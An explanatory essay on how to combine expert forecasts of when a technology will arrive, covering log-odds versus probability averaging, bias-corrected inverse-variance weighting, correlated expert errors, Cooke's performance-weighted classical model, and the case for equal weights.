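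When experts have independent evidence, the right combined estimate can lie outside the range of their forecasts. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who gather evidence separately and both arrive at 25%. If both started from 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and their combined estimate should be 10%. If both started from 10%, each has found evidence for it, and their combined estimate should be 50%. Any average of the two forecasts would be 25% in both cases, so it helps to ask experts what they would have said before they saw their own evidence.

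The essay's main objection to averaging log-odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their probability between arrival before 2035, arrival from 2035 to 2050, and anything later. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives every period 32.5%, a total of 97.5%, although one of the three must happen. Averaging the probabilities gives each period a third. A reader suggested rescaling the log-odds results to total 100%, but then the forecast for one period would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

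For single yes-or-no questions, averaging log-odds has a good record. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a rule that averages the log-odds and then pushes the result away from 50%, to correct for forecasters who are individually too cautious. On forecasts from more than 1,300 people, it beat both the median and the plain average. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected the individual forecasts for over- or underconfidence, using the same correction for everyone, and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with simple averaging. Letting the correction vary by person raised the improvement only to 28.2%.

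The choice of rule for combining estimates often matters less than it might seem. *ForecastBench* (2024) combined forecasts from three AI models in four ways, and the Brier scores ranged only from 0.194 to 0.197, well within the margin of error. The median is a reasonable default if some forecasts may be careless. It improved accuracy in the XPT, and it generally beat the average in the tournament data analysed in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026).

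### Average the probabilities, not the dates

People who combine forecasts often average the dates, which can produce a forecast that none of the forecasters believes. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a technology will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2060. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2039 to 2046, when both experts consider it unlikely to arrive. Averaging their probabilities for each year keeps both possibilities, with about half the probability around 2030 and half in the 2050s.

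*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared averaging experts' median estimates with combining their whole probability distributions first, using 49 panels of experts who had answered questions with known answers. One question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across all the panels, averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions did.

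### Correcting for bias, then weighting

None of these rules allows for one group being early on average, or for one group's errors being larger. A simple model can do both. It treats each group's estimate as the true waiting time distorted by a bias and a random error:

ln(estimate) = ln(true wait) + bias + error

Using logarithms means errors are measured as ratios, so an estimate of 10 years when the truth is 20 is as wrong as an estimate of 40. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) uses the same standard treatment of errors, which goes back to work by Robert Winkler and Robert Clemen in the 1980s. Once biases are removed, and if the errors are independent, the best weight for each estimate is proportional to one divided by the variance of its error (the square of the error's typical spread).

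Suppose technologists expect a technology in 10 years and generalists expect it in 30. In this hypothetical example, the technologists' past estimates were too short by a factor of 1.5, so their 10 years becomes 15, while the generalists' estimates had no bias. After correction, the technologists' errors had a spread of 0.6 in natural logarithms, so about two-thirds of their estimates were within a factor of 1.8 of the actual time. The generalists' errors had a spread of 0.9, so about two-thirds of their estimates were within a factor of about 2.5.

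The technologists' weight is 1 ÷ 0.6² = 2.78 and the generalists' is 1 ÷ 0.9² = 1.23, so the technologists get 69% of the total weight. The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.69 × ln 15 + 0.31 × ln 30 = 2.92, which gives a combined estimate of 18.6 years. Without the correction for bias, the same weights would have given 14 years.

The factor of 1.5 is also an estimate. If it came from ten past technologies whose factors had a spread of 0.6 in their logarithms, chance alone would make its logarithm uncertain by about 0.19 (0.6 ÷ √10). A larger source of uncertainty is whether the new technology resembles those ten, especially if the record leaves out technologies that never arrived. If the total uncertainty is 0.7, the right factor could easily be anything from 0.75 to 3, and a factor below 1 would mean that the technologists' date is too late. The variance of the technologists' estimate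 becomes 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85, and its weight falls below that of the generalists' estimate.

| | Technologists' weight | Combined estimate | 90% range | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction known exactly | 69% | 18.6 years | 8 to 42 years | 11% |
| Correction uncertain by 0.7 | 49% | 21.4 years | 7 to 62 years | 12% |

The combined date moves almost three years later, but the chance of arrival within 10 years rises slightly because the range is wider. Doubt about the technologists' record is therefore not a reason to worry less about an early arrival.

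The model also assumes that the technology will arrive eventually. If there is a 20% chance that it never does, the point by which it has an even chance of arriving moves from 18.6 years away to about 22. The model further assumes that both groups are estimating the same date with some error, which is doubtful if their estimates are too far apart. Corrected estimates of 15 and 30 years are unsurprising given the size of the errors. But if the generalists had said 100 years and the technologists 5, a gap that wide would occur less than 2% of the time under the model. In that case, it would be better to find out what the groups disagree about than to average their dates.

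### A hundred experts who share an error

The calculation assumed that the groups' errors were independent, but generalists read what technologists publish and may repeat their mistakes. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the best weight for the technologists rises from 69% to 86% and the combined estimate falls to 16.6 years. At a correlation of two-thirds, the generalists should get no weight, because their estimate is then only a noisier version of the technologists'.

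Errors are also correlated within a group, since specialists train in the same departments and read the same journals. If *n* experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average carries the information of this many independent experts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, 100 experts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Ten provide as much as 2.7, so the other ninety add very little, and adding more experts can never raise the equivalent number above 3.33 (1 ÷ 0.3).

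A small group with different training and sources can therefore deserve a lot of weight. Suppose five economists are individually as accurate as the 100 technologists and have the same correlation of 0.3 among themselves, but their errors are unrelated to the technologists'. Together, the five are as informative as 2.3 independent experts, so they should get about 41% of the weight. A simple average of all 105 answers would give them less than 5%. It is usually better to combine the answers within each group first and then combine the groups, which also prevents the group most willing to answer a survey from deciding the result.

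Averaging works best when the estimates fall on either side of the truth, which Wintle and colleagues call bracketing. If the true wait is 20 years, estimates of 10 and 30 average to the right answer. If it is 40 years, the average is off by 20, the same as the expected error from picking one of the two at random. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, so no weighted average of their forecasts could have been right.

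These correlations are hard to learn from experience. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that if experts' information can be correlated in any way, the number of past cases needed to find a nearly optimal way of combining their forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts. If their information is independent given the outcome, the same number of cases is enough however many experts there are. No field has a long enough record of new technologies to learn from when any correlation is possible, so anyone who uses a correlation such as 0.3 must assume it or borrow it from other subjects.

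### Scoring experts on test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on a test. Before giving their real forecasts, experts answer questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. The salmonella question was one of these test questions. For each question, an expert gives a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low.

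The first score, statistical accuracy, is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would do at least as badly as the expert did by chance. An expert who answers ten questions scores about 0.55 if all the true values fall inside the expert's ranges, five below the median and five above. An expert whose ranges miss six of the ten true values, three on each side, scores about 0.002.

The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so the first expert would get about 300 times the weight of the second if their ranges were equally narrow. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the organisers choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

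This can exclude many people. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 530 experts, and about three-quarters gave ranges so inaccurate that a well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance less than 5% of the time.

In an early comparison, the model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers set the weights and judged the result on the same questions, and measured success by the model's own score. Colson and Cooke dealt with the first problem in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They took 33 later studies, set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions, and checked the combined forecast on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally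 good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand. In an update covering 49 studies, performance weights won in 42.

The score is still the model's own, and it hides a trade-off between statistical accuracy and narrow ranges. On questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, performance weights were slightly less statistically accurate than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), but they scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower. Their medians were also closer to the truth. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted combination's and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted combination's, so switching from equal to performance weights cut the typical error by only about 12%. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from combining whole distributions.

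Performance weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, only eight experts received any weight when 13 of the questions were used. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions were chosen. In one of Colson and Cooke's studies, about San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights regardless of the number of test questions.

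Errors on different test questions can be related, just as different experts' errors can. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that in three social science studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, the usual score wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. For example, if an organiser tests energy experts on the prices of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries in the same year, one unexpected change in government policy could make every expert wrong on all three questions and so look incompetent.

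Even so, some experts do seem consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had answers from many real ones. If differences in performance were just luck, the real panel's average accuracy would be above the typical shuffled panel's in about half of the 49 studies. It was above in 42. This shows that skill carried over from one question to another in the same sitting, but not that it carries over to forecasts thirty years ahead.

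### The case for equal weights

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright recommend giving every expert the same weight. They accept that unequal weights would make sense if anyone knew which experts were best, but they think it is rarely possible to know this in forecasting. Track records are usually missing or not comparable, a good record may be luck, and experts may have learned something since. Experts' ratings of their own knowledge are an unreliable substitute. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) note in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that estimating weights adds further uncertainty, which equal weights avoid.

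The example of the technologists and generalists shows that equal weights may reduce accuracy only slightly. With the best weights, 69% and 31%, the combined estimate has an error spread of 0.50. Equal weights raise it to 0.54, and reversing the best weights raises it to 0.65. Someone who isn't sure which group is more accurate therefore loses little by treating them equally. Once the correction for bias is uncertain by 0.7, the best weights are almost equal.

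Choosing weights is separate from correcting bias. If technologists' dates run early by a factor of 1.5, equal weighting removes only part of the error, because half the weight still falls on dates that are too early. In the example, equal weighting gives 17.3 years without correcting the technologists' dates and 21.2 years after correcting them.

Rowe and Wright also recommend letting experts learn from each other before anyone combines their answers, preferably through the Delphi method with 5 to 20 experts from different backgrounds. In their review, Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. In one of the 12, predictions of when an event would happen became more accurate over the rounds, but predictions of whether it would happen did not. Rowe and Wright's own experiment suggests that experts should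 see each other's reasons and not just the group's average. People who saw only the average changed their forecasts more, but these changes didn't tend to improve accuracy. Seeing other people's answers can also make everyone's errors more alike, so the organiser should keep the first answers.

### Are larger and more varied panels better?

If shared error limits what a group can know, a panel should benefit more from variety than from size, though the evidence is less clear. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared 40 panels of at least ten experts each, 698 experts in all. The average correlation between experts on the same panel, based on where the true answers fell in their ranges, was 0.39. If their errors were equally correlated, 100 experts would provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones.

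In panels with more experts, the experts' ranges tended to be slightly more accurate, but the average of their medians tended to be further from the truth. Ranges also tended to be better and averages worse when experts disagreed about whether the true value was higher or lower. These relationships were all weak, and the 40 panels covered different subjects, so the study can't show what adding an economist to a panel of engineers would do.

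The results for averages are especially fragile because a few errors were huge. In one case, the combined forecast was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. Cooke found that the average percentage error didn't stabilize as he added more forecasts, because larger and larger errors kept appearing.

The method of combining the experts' answers affected accuracy much more than the size of the panel did. In the 49 panels of the 2020 study, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. Combining their distributions with equal weights reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value, and weighting them by the experts' performance reduced it to 2.2 times. Cooke concludes that people who want better forecasts should look for better experts rather than bigger crowds, but his figures are even stronger evidence for asking experts for probabilities.

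### No test questions for a new technology

Cooke's model works best when the test questions resemble the real one. Food safety experts, for example, can be tested on last year's salmonella results before they forecast next year's. Fusion scientists can't be tested on when earlier fusion industries arrived, because there haven't been any. Wintle and colleagues note that in emerging technologies it is nearly impossible to prove who the best judge is. Even in established fields, Colson and Cooke could only check the model by using experts' performance on some test questions to predict their performance on others, because the events the panels had been asked about were rarely observed.

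As a partial substitute, the organisers can ask about smaller milestones due soon, such as next year's battery price or the length of task that an AI system will complete. These questions are in the right field, but the XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long run. The organisers can also ask about results that exist but haven't been published, which Cooke and colleagues say often turn up once someone has defined the real question precisely. Asking a fusion scientist to predict the result of a laboratory's latest materials test could show whether they understand the materials, but not whether they can judge how long a power plant takes to build.

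Questions about other technologies test judgement of timing more directly. An organiser could choose little-known inventions, describe each as it stood in a certain year, and ask how long it took to reach a given level of sales. The set should include failures, so that experts sometimes have to answer that an invention still hasn't reached that level. But technologists may do badly on these questions because they don't know the other industries, and still be right about their own.

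Forecasts can also be judged by their written reasons, which doesn't require waiting for the outcome. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* tested this on tournament questions by taking the first thirty forecasts and keeping the ten or twenty with the best explanations, according to various measures. Several of these measures made the average forecast significantly more accurate, but fewer improved on the median of all thirty. Selecting for good explanations may therefore help mainly by removing wild guesses, which already have little effect on the median.

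If none of these methods settles the weights, a forecaster can still check whether they matter. After the correction in the worked example, the combined estimate is 15 years if the technologists get all the weight and 30 if the generalists do. A company considering a factory that would pay for itself in 12 years might build it under either estimate, but if the factory needed 20 years, the decision would depend on the weights.
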